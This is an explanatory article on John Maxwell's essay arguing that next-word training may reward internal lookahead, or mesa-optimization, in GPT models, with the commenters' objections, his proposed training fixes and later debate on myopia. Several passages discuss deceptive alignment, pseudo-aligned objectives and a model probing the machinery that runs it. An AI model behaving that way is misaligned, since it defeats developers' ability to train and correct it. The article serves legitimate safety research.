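# "Why GPT wants to mesa-optimize": John Maxwell's argument that next-word prediction rewards planning ahead

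## Next-word prediction, beam search and mesa-optimization

John Maxwell published the essay "Why GPT wants to mesa-optimize & how we might change this" in September 2020 on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for research on making AI systems do what their developers intend. He asks whether GPT, OpenAI's series of language models, could learn to plan ahead from being trained only to predict the next word. The term "mesa-optimize" comes from a 2019 paper. Roughly, a trained network mesa-optimizes if it searches internally for good options even though no programmer wrote that search into it.

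GPT-3 was a few months old when Maxwell wrote the essay. OpenAI had built it much like GPT-2, its 2019 predecessor, but with more than a hundred times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). It could translate, do small sums and write passable fiction from a short prompt. In July 2020, a writer using the pseudonym orthonormal considered what a still larger model might do in a post called "Developmental Stages of GPTs". Orthonormal observed that GPT-2 used to lose track of the plot in its own stories, while GPT-3 could follow the plot and have sensible things happen, but could not plan its way to a satisfying ending. Orthonormal would be "somewhat surprised" if GPT-4 had the same failing. Maxwell's essay grew out of the discussion that followed. Maxwell says the first half tries to state an existing argument more crisply, while the proposals in the second half are original.

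### How the model trains

A GPT model takes text as input and returns a probability for every token that might come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. Each run of the network, called a forward pass, produces only one such probability distribution. A separate program then picks a token and adds it to the text.

In training, developers score these distributions against text that already exists. For the token that actually comes next, the model incurs a loss of

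−log P(x_t | x_1 … x_{t−1})

where x_t is the token at position t and the terms after the bar are all the tokens before it. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 on the right token costs about 0.1, a probability of 0.5 costs about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. The loss for a text is the sum over its positions. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, then nudges every parameter in whatever direction lowers the loss, and repeats this over an enormous body of text.

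Hugging Face's tutorial *How to generate text* (2020) uses a toy model that, after "The", gives "nice" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4. After "The nice" it gives "woman" 0.4, and after "The dog" it gives "has" 0.9. If the training text reads "The dog has", the loss is 0.916 for "dog" and 0.105 for "has", or about 1.02 in total. This equals −log 0.36, where 0.36 (0.4 × 0.9) is the probability of the two words together. The probability of a text of any length is likewise the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before, so lowering the loss token by token raises the probability that the model assigns to whole texts.

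This loss is lowest on average when a model's probabilities match the real frequencies of the next word, not when the model puts all its confidence in the single best word. Suppose two words each follow a context half the time. A model that gives both a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69. A model that gives one of them 0.9 and the other 0.1 has a loss of 0.105 in half the cases and 2.303 in the other half, an average of 1.20. The ideal model is therefore unsure where writers are unpredictable.

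Every prediction in training starts from the real text up to that position, never from the model's own output. Researchers call this teacher forcing. The toy model rates "nice" above "dog", but its input at the next position is still "The dog", because those are the words in the text. Its preference for "nice" increases the loss at one position but doesn't change the inputs that follow. This kind of training never samples words from the model's distribution, so no prediction can alter the text still to come. It is also fast, because all the inputs exist in advance and the hardware can process every position of a text at once, with a mask that hides later tokens from each position. Companies now add further stages, such as reinforcement learning, in which models train on text they have generated, but Maxwell's argument concerns only next-token prediction.

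### How a program generates text from the model

During generation, by contrast, a program runs the model on a prompt, picks a token from the resulting distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. From the second token on, the input therefore includes the model's own earlier output, along with any mistakes in it.

The program needs a rule for picking each token. It can sample, drawing a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so that in the toy model "dog" follows "The" four times in ten. Or it can be greedy, always taking the most probable token. From "The", the greedy rule picks "nice" and then "woman", a phrase with a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. Hugging Face gives "The dog has" a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The greedy rule misses this more probable phrase because it picks "nice" over "dog" without checking which words could follow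 each.

Scoring every possible continuation and keeping the best is infeasible because there are too many. With GPT-2's vocabulary, there are about 2.5 billion continuations of two tokens and about 10^47 of ten. Lecture notes for the University of Notre Dame's *Natural Language Processing* (2023) state that finding the most probable string is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known efficient method works in every case, and that people therefore use an approximate method, beam search, in practice.

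Beam search carries several partial continuations forward at once. The number it carries is the beam width. With a width of 2, the toy example runs as follows:

1. The program scores all first words after "The" and keeps the best two, "nice" (0.5) and "dog" (0.4). It drops every other word.
2. It extends each survivor by every word in the vocabulary and multiplies the probabilities. The best extension of "nice" is "nice woman", at 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. The best extension of "dog" is "dog has", at 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.
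3. It ranks all these extensions in a single list and again keeps two, with "The dog has" now in front.

To produce a longer text, the program repeats the second and third steps until the surviving strings reach an end marker, then returns the string with the highest probability. At width 2, it scores about 100,000 candidates per step, so ten tokens require roughly a million scores, compared with 10^47 for the exhaustive method.

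In this small case, one can check that beam search has found the most probable path. "Woman" is the most likely word after "nice", so no path that starts with "nice" can have a probability above 0.20. The other words after "dog" have a combined probability of at most 0.1, which limits those paths to 0.04. First words other than "nice" and "dog" have a combined probability of 0.1, so no path through them can exceed 0.1.

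There is no such guarantee in general, as Hugging Face acknowledges. But the tutorial's claim that beam search always finds a more probable output than greedy search is slightly too strong. Suppose the first word is A with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.4. The best word after A has probability 0.3, so that sequence has probability 0.15. B has two continuations with probability 0.5 each, so both of its sequences have probability 0.20. A beam of width 2 keeps B's two sequences and drops A's. If the next word is certain after A's sequence but split evenly among ten words after each of B's, greedy search ends up with an output of probability 0.15 and beam search with one of 0.02. Beam search looks further ahead than greedy search, but it still discards options based on their probability so far.

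Highly probable text can still be bad. When Hugging Face had GPT-2 continue a sentence about walking a dog, the output from greedy decoding soon became repetitive, and beam search with a width of 5 still produced repetitions. Slides for Charles University's *LLM Inference* (2025) give a more extreme case, in which the most probable output is an empty string. Beam search works well for translation and summarization, where the length of the output is fairly predictable. It does poorly in open-ended writing, partly because people do not write by stringing together the most likely words, an explanation Hugging Face takes from work by Ari Holtzman and colleagues.

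### Search inside the network

Ordinary beam search is a program that engineers write and wrap around a trained model. They choose its width and the quantity it maximizes, and they can switch it off. In mesa-optimization, a search arises inside the network through training.

The term "mesa-optimization" comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. They count a system as an optimizer if it searches internally through possibilities, such as outputs or plans, for those that score well on an objective that the system itself represents. A bottle cap is designed to keep water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for anything. Gradient descent is an optimizer, since it searches through settings of a network's parameters for ones with a low loss. The paper calls gradient descent the base optimizer and the loss the base objective.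 If the network it finds also runs a search of its own, that network is a mesa-optimizer, and the objective used in its search is the mesa-objective. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger described "mesa" as the Greek opposite of "meta", so a mesa-optimizer sits below another optimizer, whereas a meta-optimizer sits above one.

Evolution is the usual example. It selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans make their own plans, often for goals that have little to do with descendants. A network's mesa-objective can likewise differ from its training objective. Gradient descent keeps whatever scores well on the training data, so a mesa-objective only has to lead to good predictions there. On other inputs, it may lead to outputs quite different from those that would minimize the loss. Hubinger and colleagues call such a model pseudo-aligned.

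Many networks surely do well without any internal search, relying instead on learned heuristics that each fit one kind of case. Suppose a line of verse ends in "night" and the model has to predict the line after it. A network trained on a lot of poetry could simply raise the probability of "light" and "bright" when the next line is about to end. It could also have learned that poets rarely end a line on a word with few rhymes, and lower the probability of such words near the end of a line. Neither heuristic involves considering any particular continuation. A network that searched would use lookahead, which means computing possible later tokens in order to predict the present one. At the start of the line, it would generate several candidate endings, work out a line leading to each, score the results for sense and rhyme, and use the best one to predict the next word.

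On ordinary verse, both networks might give nearly the same probabilities and so have nearly the same loss. But if "rhymes with night" were replaced by "persuades the reader to hand over a password", a search of this kind could look for persuasive lines, while a stock of easy rhymes would be no help. Maxwell made this distinction in the comments under the essay, using learning which words are easy to rhyme as the example of a heuristic. Heuristics worried Maxwell much less because they are harder to modify and misuse for planning in unexpected domains.

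A heuristic applied outside the cases it fits tends to produce nonsense, which is usually harmless and easy to spot, but a search with the wrong objective can stay competent in unfamiliar situations and find effective ways to achieve something nobody asked for. The extreme case in the 2019 paper is a mesa-optimizer that works out what its training favours and does it only because that serves a different objective.

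The line between search and heuristics is not sharp. One commenter asked whether a model would count as mesa-optimizing if it weighed in parallel several directions a text might take and used the most likely to predict the next word. Maxwell answered that this "isn't really a binary" and that the definition was not important. He cared whether the mechanism for weighing possibilities about text could also weigh possibilities in other domains, which would depend on whether it looked more like beam search or more like a set of heuristics specific to prose.

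*Risks from Learned Optimization* left open when to expect training to produce a mesa-optimizer. It did suggest that developers might be able to prevent mesa-optimizers from arising, instead of having to align them afterwards. Beam search illustrates the kind of computation that would have to arise in a language model. The network would extend several continuations and compare them within a single forward pass, using a procedure that gradient descent had encoded in its parameters.

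## Does next-word training reward looking ahead?

Maxwell's argument depends on four premises:

1. Looking ahead makes next-word predictions more accurate.
2. Training therefore pushes the network's parameters towards computations that look ahead.
3. A transformer, the kind of network GPT is, can fit such a search into the limited number of steps in one forward pass.
4. A network that has learned to search ahead in one kind of text may use the same search elsewhere, including to make plans.

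Commenters challenged much of this, and Maxwell raised several doubts himself.

### The cheese poem

Maxwell's example is a four-line poem about cheeses. The first two lines rhyme "white" with "night", and the third begins "Cheddar is". Maxwell expects any decent language model to rate "orange" as the most likely next word. But hardly anything rhymes with "orange", so a poet who writes it will struggle to finish the couplet. The poem uses "marigold" instead, which rhymes with the last line, "Unless you let it get too old".

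Maxwell compares two predictors at this point in the text. One is the plain model. The other is "beam search amplified GPT", or amplified GPT for short, which makes its prediction in three steps:

1. It runs beam search with the plain model, starting from the text so far, to get a set of multi-word completions.
2. It works out how the first words of those completions are distributed.
3. It takes a weighted average of that distribution and the plain model's own next-word distribution.

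Maxwell argues that beam search will find many ways to continue from "marigold" and few from "orange", so amplified GPT will come closer to the real text. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this. Suppose beam search returns ten completions, eight starting with "marigold", one with "orange" and one with some other word, and amplified GPT weights the two distributions equally.

| Next word | Plain model | Beam search | Equal mixture | Loss, plain model | Loss, mixture |
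|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| orange | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 1.05 |
| marigold | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 2.30 | 0.80 |

Amplified GPT lowers the loss by 1.50 on Maxwell's poem, but it would raise the loss by 0.54 on a poem that continued with "orange". Counting only poems that continue with one of these two words, amplified GPT lowers the average loss only if "marigold" is right more than about 26% of the time (0.54 divided by 2.04). The plain model's probabilities imply 14% (0.1 out of 0.7).

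Beam search uses only the plain model's probabilities, so it is not obvious why the two should disagree. The 0.6 for "orange" is already the combined probability of every continuation that starts with "orange". If the word is hard to rhyme, the model may spread that 0.6 thinly over many weak second lines, but their probabilities still add up to 0.6. A search that added up all continuations would give the same prediction as the plain model.

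Beam search gives a different answer because it keeps only the most probable completions. Suppose "orange" has 600 continuations with a probability of 0.001 each, and eight of the continuations of "marigold" have a probability of 0.01 each. Beam search ranks those eight highest, even though "orange" is six times as likely overall. Amplified GPT therefore does better only if writers favour words with a few strong continuations over words with many weak ones. In rhyming verse they probably do, because poets choose the end of one line with the next in mind, but it is less clear that reporters do.

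The search also has to reach the rhyme. "Old" comes seven words after "marigold", and until then, being easy to rhyme doesn't raise the score of "marigold". A narrow beam could fill up with continuations of "orange" and drop "marigold" before the end of the line.

### Does lookahead improve prediction?

A commenter called capybaralet, who had not yet read the essay, doubted that beam search could help even in principle. Capybaralet argued that GPT learns to predict the next word and never trains on its own output, so it should match the true probability of each word given the text before it. That probability already reflects whatever the possible continuations imply about the next word. Capybaralet appealed to conservation of expected evidence, the rule that anyone who expects further evidence to shift a belief in a known direction should shift it now.

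Suppose the plain model in the illustration is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match the real frequencies. "Marigold" is then right in 14% of the cases where one of the two words comes next, and mixing in the beam search results raises the average loss in those cases by about 0.25. If poets instead choose "marigold" half the time, mixing lowers the average loss by 0.48. Lookahead can help only where the plain model's probabilities are wrong, and only if the search moves them in the right direction.

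Capybaralet conceded that a network might sometimes have to approximate beam search to estimate the true probability efficiently in one forward pass. Maxwell answered that this was the possibility the essay explores. Another commenter, nostalgebraist, repeated that an optimal predictor would already have the benefits of lookahead "priced in". Maxwell agreed that nothing could improve a perfect predictor, but he was talking about what training encourages while the predictor is still imperfect, and he expected it to stay imperfect after training. That answers the objection in principle but leaves open whether real models make the kind of error that beam search corrects.

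Nostalgebraist had a separate reason to doubt it. Predicting text is like predicting the weather, where even the best possible forecast gets worse quickly with each step ahead. People write to tell readers things they could not have worked out from the first part of the text, so the rest is bound to contain surprises. The model also has only the text to go on, with no information about who wrote it or for whom. Thinking ahead helps find good moves in chess, but a language model has to predict what a particular author does next, and its predictions soon diverge from what the author wrote. "Orange" might even be the right prediction if the author were illustrating Maxwell's point, though in Maxwell's own essay the next token after "Cheddar is" was an ellipsis.

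Accuracy does decay fast. A predictor that gets each word right 70% of the time, independently, gets eight in a row right about 6% of the time. Maxwell replied that even inaccurate lookahead is useful if it improves the next-word distribution. He thought lookahead would almost certainly beat random guessing, since even topic models do, and they track little more than which subjects a text is about. The cheese poem supports him, because it is easy to guess that its last line will end on a rhyme even though nobody could guess the line word for word.

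They also disagreed about how much a model can infer about a text's author. Maxwell asked whether OpenAI had stripped authors and titles from the training data. Nostalgebraist said that a byline is just more text and doesn't guarantee who wrote the rest, and demonstrated this by putting Maxwell's byline in the comment. Maxwell replied that his name at the top still makes him far more likely to be the author, and that if people can spot a fake byline, a model could in principle too.

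Maxwell raised a version of the objection about surprise in the essay itself. He wrote that a search for predictable completions may not help if human writing regularly departs from what is predictable. Whenever the real next word does not begin any of the completions, giving beam search half the weight halves that word's probability, which adds 0.69 to the loss. Giving it a tenth of the weight adds only 0.11, but the gains shrink as well.

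### The missing beam search option

Maxwell noticed that OpenAI's interface to GPT-3 did not seem to offer beam search. He suggested that OpenAI might have tried it and found that it didn't improve the text because GPT-3 was already looking ahead internally. That would mean GPT-3 was "already mesa-optimizing".

The simpler explanation, which Maxwell also gave, is that beam search produces repetitive text. One commenter said that beam search had never worked for networks of this kind, going back to at least 2015, though others pointed to translation as an exception. A commenter with about eight months' experience of language modelling added that beam search quickly settles on one typical response, has no good way to compare completions of different lengths, and needs separate tuning for each narrow use. This commenter had found it better to adjust the settings for ordinary sampling.

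OpenAI would have had reason to leave out beam search whether or not GPT-3 looked ahead, so the omission is hardly evidence of internal search. The omission also doesn't show that lookahead is useless for prediction. Maxwell noted that beam search might make next-word predictions more accurate even if it generates dull text.

### A test with GPT-2

Maxwell thought it would be straightforward to build amplified GPT and check whether it assigns a higher probability to real text. A researcher would take text outside the model's training data and, at every position, run beam search from the real words so far, form the mixture and record the loss on the real next word. They could then compare the average loss with the plain model's. Maxwell suggested trying different weightings for the mixture.

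The search makes this slow, but it is feasible for a small model. With a beam width of 10 and a horizon of eight words, each position takes 71 runs of the network, one for the first word and ten for each of the other seven. None of the commenters reported trying it, and Maxwell gave no results.

A lower loss for amplified GPT would show that lookahead provides information the plain model has not used. No improvement would be harder to interpret, because lookahead might be useless or the model might already be doing it. Maxwell recommended GPT-2 over GPT-3 for this reason. A negative result on a finished model would not have reassured him, since lookahead might have helped earlier in training. He thought a network could develop a search during that period and then use it for other things. Running the test on copies of the model saved throughout training would address this. If lookahead helped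 early copies but not later ones, that would suggest the model had learned to get the same benefit on its own, though possibly through heuristics.

### Would training find a search?

Maxwell concludes that if amplified GPT does predict better, training shifts the parameters "towards the sort of computational structure" that would make the same predictions. But the training loss depends only on the network's output probabilities, not on how the network computes them. After the cheese poem, gradient descent raises the probability of "marigold" in that context. The network could achieve this by memorizing the poem, or by lowering the probability of "orange" at the end of any line of verse. Maxwell concedes that learning which words are easy to rhyme might usually be easier than search, and that it is unclear how often situations like the poem arise.

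One commenter asked why improving performance would be enough for training to produce lookahead, since gradient descent will never find most of the programs that would improve a model's predictions. Maxwell replied that the outcome probably depends on complicated details of how the loss varies with the parameters, and that "hoping and praying" that training won't stumble on lookahead is not a robust safety plan. The commenter accepted this but still cared how likely it was. Maxwell was defending taking the possibility seriously, which requires much less evidence than showing that training favours search.

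His one argument that search might beat heuristics was that "generality takes fewer parameters". A single lookahead mechanism could serve many writing tasks, whereas heuristics have to cover them one by one. He expected GPT-4 either to remain unable to plan a satisfying ending or to develop some general form of internal lookahead, though probably not literal beam search. He said he did not know which was more likely. Nostalgebraist disagreed, arguing that beam search would take a lot of parameters to build inside a network and bring only small benefits, so there was no reason to expect the computation to divide neatly into a predictor and a search that uses it.

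Later in the discussion, Maxwell also suspected that GPT would be "biased towards avoiding mesa-optimization and making use of heuristics". He therefore suggested that anyone who wanted to produce a mesa-optimizer for study should choose problems with little structure for heuristics to exploit. One idea was to train a GPT-style network to list cities in the order of the shortest route through them, using maps where always going to the nearest city gives a poor route. Ordinary prose has far more structure than such maps, so by this reasoning one would expect a search to develop elsewhere first.

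### Fitting a search into one forward pass

Each layer of a transformer works on the output of the one before. GPT-3 has 96 layers. The number of layers limits how many dependent steps the network can complete before it outputs a prediction. Many optimization methods need a long sequence of steps. Simulated annealing, for example, improves a solution through many small random changes. Maxwell thought beam search would be unusually easy for a transformer because it needs far fewer steps in sequence. He also thought beam search resembled what transformers learn to do in general, which is to find data from the previous step that score highly on some criterion, do some computation on them and pass the result on.

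The resemblance is loose, however. Ordinary beam search runs the entire network for every word it adds, whereas GPT-3 would have only 12 layers per word if it looked eight words ahead within a single forward pass. In those 12 layers, it would have to predict the next word for several candidates at once, so the internal search would use a much cruder predictor than the full model. Maxwell acknowledged that the number of steps would limit how far ahead the network could look. Another commenter noted that a transformer uses the same amount of computation on every token, even a difficult one such as the end of a line.

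Maxwell also suggested that a system that already looks a short way ahead might need only a small change to look further, which would help it predict chess moves, for instance. His intuition was that this could hold for recurrent networks, which apply the same step repeatedly, but not for GPT-3. Nostalgebraist agreed. Each layer of a transformer has its own parameters, so a step learned in one layer is not automatically available in the next.

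### From verse to chess

Maxwell worries that a model might discover lookahead and then "modify and misuse" it. Suppose the training text includes chess problems with captions such as "black to move and win in 6 turns". A model with internal lookahead could predict the printed solution better by searching for games in which Black wins even though White plays very well. Maxwell calls this spontaneous internal planning and says that training encourages it because it helps predict solutions. He fears that a model might then plan in other contexts, or search for whatever idea scores highest on some attribute that happens to correlate with harm.

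The chess problem is demanding for a single forward pass because it involves a sequence of eleven moves, six by Black and five by White, each depending on the ones before. Training rewards the search directly, since the problems are in the training text and the goal is still to predict what comes next. The example therefore shows how a text predictor could come to plan a chess game, but not that it would apply this planning to a goal that never helped with prediction. Maxwell writes, "Who knows what other contexts spontaneous internal planning might get used in", but he offers no mechanism for that step.

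How far lookahead would carry over depends on what kind of lookahead it is. A commenter tested Maxwell's distinction with a smaller example, the choice between "a" and "an", which requires knowing the next word. The commenter thought such situations arise "very frequently, perhaps universally", and that GPT already looked ahead in effect, though probably by using concepts that span many tokens, such as the idea a sentence conveys or a half-finished idiom, rather than beam search. Maxwell said this sounded like learned heuristics.

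A network could handle this example with or without comparing alternatives. To predict "an", it has to estimate how likely the next word is to start with a vowel sound. It could do this by listing likely nouns and adding up the probabilities of those that take "an", which is a very short lookahead. If the context already points to one noun, it only has to retrieve that noun and match the article to it. Researchers can't tell from the article alone which method a network used, and they have since looked inside trained models to find out.

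The commenter didn't find the distinction very reassuring anyway. The commenter argued that transformers work well partly because they consider several possibilities in parallel and pick the one that looks best, and that they will do this in any domain they train on. Knowledge of practically every field helps to predict text, so the search wouldn't have to spread from poetry to other fields. A model that can predict an answer about how to fix an oil leak may already be comparing ways to fix it. The commenter still doubted that GPT-3 in particular would attack the systems it runs on, because it could not infer enough about itself and its situation.

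Capybaralet saw no need to worry about internal lookahead until it extended to things outside the intended software environment, such as the hardware or the people using it. Maxwell asked whether there was an easy way to detect that, or to confine a model's lookahead to particular domains. If not, he thought it might be easier to prevent mesa-optimization.

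## Training changes meant to remove the incentive, and the debate on myopia

Maxwell proposed two ways to remove the reward for lookahead. One changes what the model has to predict. The other keeps next-word prediction but filters the updates that gradient descent makes.

### Predicting masked words

Google trained its 2018 model BERT by hiding words in a text and having the model predict them from the words on both sides. Maxwell's first fix is to train language models this way. In the cheese poem, a model filling the gap after "Cheddar is" has the last line, which ends in "old", in its input, so it can find "marigold" without predicting any continuation. Maxwell thought this would reduce the incentive for lookahead but not remove it. For instance, working out where each possible move leads would still help a model guess a strong chess player's hidden move.

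It is less clear how such a model would write new text, since a blank page has no text after the gap. Maxwell hoped it could write by editing. A program could maintain a population of texts on one topic, use BERT to mutate and recombine them, and select the most plausible. Editing also lets later passages influence earlier ones. A model that has described an aircraft's engine and then its wings could go back and revise the engine to suit the wings.

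The commenter with eight months' experience of language modelling, who had not trained BERT models, doubted that this would work well, because an editor has to decide which passage to remove and how long the replacement should be, and neither BERT's training nor GPT's teaches that efficiently. The commenter also noted that the two methods differ only in which words they hide, so developers can mix them. GPT's training always hides everything after the current position, and the commenter suspected that the more often training does this, the easier it is to get good text from the model. If so, reducing the incentive to look ahead by hiding the later text less often would also make good text harder to get.

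### Filtering the updates

Maxwell's second fix compares the plain model during training with amplified GPT, which mixes in the first words that beam search finds. Maxwell calls the approach "stunting", a term from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for deliberately holding back a system's development. There are five versions:

1. If amplified GPT gives the actual next word a higher probability than the plain model does, skip the update.
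2. Add a penalty to the loss that pushes the plain model away from whatever amplified GPT predicts.
3. Track the updates towards and away from amplified GPT, and rescale them so that the average movement towards it is about zero.
4. Balance the updates in the same way, but against samples from a beam of unlimited width. An ordinary beam gives no probability to words that begin none of its completions, so lookahead involving those words could escape the filter.
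5. Train a separate "lookahead amplifier" to improve the plain model's predictions by any kind of lookahead it can find, and balance the updates against that. In production, run the amplifier openly on top of the stunted model.

Maxwell expected version 1 to slow training only to the extent that lookahead was a problem. This estimate includes the slowdown from skipped updates but not from the searches, which would run the network dozens of extra times at every training position.

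Version 1 also teaches the model false probabilities. In the earlier cheese poem example, the plain model gives "marigold" a probability of 0.1 and amplified GPT gives it 0.45, so version 1 skips the update whenever "marigold" is the true word. When the true word is "orange", amplified GPT gives it a lower probability than the plain model does (0.35 against 0.6), so the update goes through, raising "orange" and lowering "marigold". The model in effect trains on poems with every "marigold" removed, and it learns that the word never comes next.

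The probability of "marigold" stops falling only when beam search no longer favours the word. Suppose again that each strong continuation of "marigold" has a tenth of that word's probability, while "orange" spreads its probability over 600 continuations. Beam search then ranks the "marigold" continuations first until the word is a sixtieth as likely as "orange", at a probability of about 0.011. Below that point the filter instead blocks updates towards "orange" and allows those towards "marigold", so the probability of "marigold" stays around 1%. If poets choose the two words equally often, the average loss in these cases rises from 1.41 to 2.42, whereas ordinary training would reduce it to 1.05.

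Version 3 repairs part of this. Let q be the true share of "marigold" among poems that continue with one of the two words, p the share the model gives it, and s the factor by which the balancing rule shrinks updates towards amplified GPT. The upward and downward pushes on "marigold" cancel when

s · q(1 − p) = (1 − q) · p

In ordinary training, s = 1, so p = q. In version 1, s = 0 for as long as beam search favours "marigold", so p = 0. If version 3 halves the updates towards amplified GPT and poets use the two words equally often, p settles at a third. The model no longer learns to rule out "marigold", but it still underestimates how often poets use the word. If the rule had to balance the updates within this one kind of poem, p would stay at its starting value of 14% whatever poets wrote.

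Both versions use only the model's probabilities, so they would suppress some heuristics along with search. For example, a model that has merely learned that "orange" is hard to rhyme will also raise the probability of "marigold". Maxwell had no objection to such heuristics.

Maxwell saw a different flaw in version 2. To avoid agreeing with amplified GPT, a model has to know what amplified GPT would predict, and it could learn to search in order to find out. Maxwell considered version 1 safer but thought it might have the same problem. The practitioner commenter doubted version 2 because, in their experience, attempts to lower a model's most likely word and raise the runner-up tend to flatten the whole distribution or move probability to a long tail of bad words.

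Maxwell wasn't sure how to carry out version 4. If the samples followed the model's own probabilities, their first words would have the same distribution as the plain model's predictions, and there would be nothing to balance against. The method would also need a rule for favouring certain continuations.

Version 5 is the least specified, but it addresses the loss of accuracy, because the amplifier can restore in production the lookahead that stunting kept out of the model. Maxwell said he wouldn't be shocked if the combination outperformed ordinary GPT, since the amplifier might learn kinds of lookahead that GPT could not. During training, developers would keep checking that the plain model with lookahead beats the plain model alone, ideally using a form of lookahead that they had not used for stunting.

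### What the filter could miss

Some searches don't involve looking ahead in a text. Maxwell's example is a description of a newly discovered animal, which a model could predict better by working out what the animal must be like, perhaps with something resembling a genetic algorithm. This search would be over possible animals instead of continuations, so a filter built around continuations might not catch it.

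Maxwell also raised the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem, in which an optimizer blocked from one route to a result takes the closest route still open. He thought the problem was relatively tractable here, because stunting removes the reward for any sort of lookahead in the cases where amplified GPT predicts better. The practitioner commenter expected the model to learn lookahead "in the null space of beam search", meaning kinds that beam search misses. In the cheese poem, for example, a search that stopped after four words would not reach the rhyme on "old", so the filter would not prevent a model from learning to anticipate it.

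Another objection is that using the amplifier in production only moves the search from inside the network to outside it. Maxwell granted that the whole system could still make harmful plans. But he thought engineers understand an external search for plausible text better than a mysterious objective inside a network, and can adjust its strength without retraining. He also thought such a search was very unlikely to look for weaknesses in the machinery that runs it, which an agent inside the network might do.

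The practitioner commenter wanted a setting in which a model reliably learns to search, so that researchers could see whether the fixes prevent it. Maxwell suggested the travelling-salesman problem, the shortest-route task described earlier. Suppose a salesman starts at kilometre 0 on a straight road and has to visit towns at −1.5, 1 and 5, without returning to the start. Always going to the nearest unvisited town gives a route of 10 km, but starting with the town at −1.5 gives one of 8 km. The correct first "word" therefore depends on the later legs. Maxwell proposed starting with easy maps and moving to harder ones. Researchers could then train one network normally and another with a fix, and compare their routes and internal workings. If the network trained with the fix still found the best routes, that would be evidence against the fix.

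### What "myopic" means

Later discussion of the same worry often used the word "myopia". Its main concern was deceptive alignment, the case mentioned earlier of a model that does what training favours only to serve another goal. A model that cared about nothing beyond its next prediction would have no reason to do this. But people used "myopic" for different things:

- A **myopic objective** is a training loss that scores each prediction only on the very next token.
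- **Myopic computation** means that each forward pass computes only what its own prediction needs.
- **Myopic goals** mean that the model does not choose outputs for their effect on later text, later training or the world.

Next-token prediction is a myopic objective, but it does not guarantee myopic computation. In a text that begins "The Eiffel Tower", the next word is almost certainly "is", and a model needs no geography to predict it. Yet janus (2023), in *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, points to research in which language models retrieved facts about a subject as soon as its name appeared, long before a question about it. Retrieving facts early is useful because attention lets a transformer use its earlier results in later predictions. When the model fails to predict "Paris" later in the text, gradient descent also adjusts the computations at "Tower" that could have helped. If capacity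 is limited, the model may give up a little accuracy on an easy token to prepare for a hard one.

Training still doesn't reward the model for choosing outputs that help with later ones. Caspar Oesterheld illustrated this in a comment under janus's post. Suppose one part of a model predicts the tenth Fibonacci number, 55, and a weaker part then has to predict the eleventh. The first part could help by writing 55.0000000000034, which hides the ninth number, 34, in the decimals. But in training the second part receives the true text, "55", without the 34, so the added decimals only make the first prediction worse.

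For this reason, janus calls training on human text "consequence-blind". The guarantee is weaker when the training data includes text that language models wrote, because the model's predictions may then be correlated with the text it has to predict. A consequence-blind objective also does not ensure that the trained model has myopic goals, since a network can score well in training while pursuing something else.

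Maxwell's lookahead can satisfy all three definitions. A model that works out that the next noun is "orangutan" to predict "an" computes something about later text, but only for its present prediction. It lacks what janus calls cognitive myopia, which means not thinking about the future at all. According to janus, enforcing cognitive myopia would probably be a significant handicap, because many tasks require some anticipation.

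### Testing for non-myopia

In *Steering Behaviour* (2022), Evan Murphy and Megan Kinniment defined a non-myopic language model as one that accepts a higher loss on the next token to get a lower loss over several tokens. They tested InstructGPT models, versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. Each prompt told the model to choose at random between two options, labelled A and B, one toxic and one helpful. The labels themselves are harmless, so they thought that avoiding the toxic option's label would show that the model was anticipating the text after it.

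Across 1,088 such prompts, three of the four InstructGPT models clearly favoured the helpful option's label. The original GPT-3 models showed almost no preference, as did the InstructGPT models when both options were toxic or both were helpful. But Murphy and Kinniment realized that a myopic model could produce the same result. The label "A" appears next to offensive text in the prompt, and a model could have learned to avoid tokens that appear near such text. They also learned that OpenAI had made most of these models by supervised training on human demonstrations and highly rated samples, without reinforcement learning. A model trained this way still learns to predict fixed text one token at a time, so there was less reason to expect non-myopia than they had supposed.

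*Steering Behaviour* described a planned follow-up that would compare prompts where the label alone is a complete answer with prompts where the model would have to repeat the whole option. It argued that stronger avoidance in the second case would indicate non-myopia. In the comments, one reader objected that a model could show the same bias because its prompt described an inoffensive assistant, because developers had trained it to imitate a model with that prompt, or because they had rewarded inoffensive conversations. The reader saw no reason to call the behaviour myopic in one case and non-myopic in another.

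The commenter gwern used "myopic" in another sense, for a model that ignores every token after the next. In an informal test, GPT-3 favored "a" when a description pointed to a tiger, but split about 55 to 45 between "a" and "an" when it pointed to an orangutan. Murphy and Kinniment replied that this was compatible with their definition of myopia, because the model guessed the animal only to predict the article. Another commenter doubted that myopia within a sentence mattered, since generating text with beam search would remove most of it and the commenter found it hard to believe that this would make a model much safer or more dangerous. *Simulator framing and confusions about LLMs* lists as a common confusion the idea that GPT-style transformers are purely myopic, but expresses some doubt that anyone believes it.

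Evan Hubinger, lead author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, had distinguished per-step from per-episode myopia. A per-step myopic agent optimizes only for its current step, while a per-episode one optimizes for the rest of the current episode but nothing after it. He argued that his own safety proposal, AI safety via market making, had an advantage because it would work with per-step myopic agents. Developers could then check for per-step myopia, which might make deceptive alignment much easier to prevent.

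Reinforcement learning from human feedback changes the objective. The model writes a whole answer, people or a model of their preferences score it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Training can therefore reward an early word for the words it leads to. Some commenters concluded that this training had destroyed a valuable safety property of GPT. Paul Christiano, who worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, disagreed. He didn't think GPT had the kind of myopia relevant to deceptive alignment "any more or less" than models tuned on human feedback.

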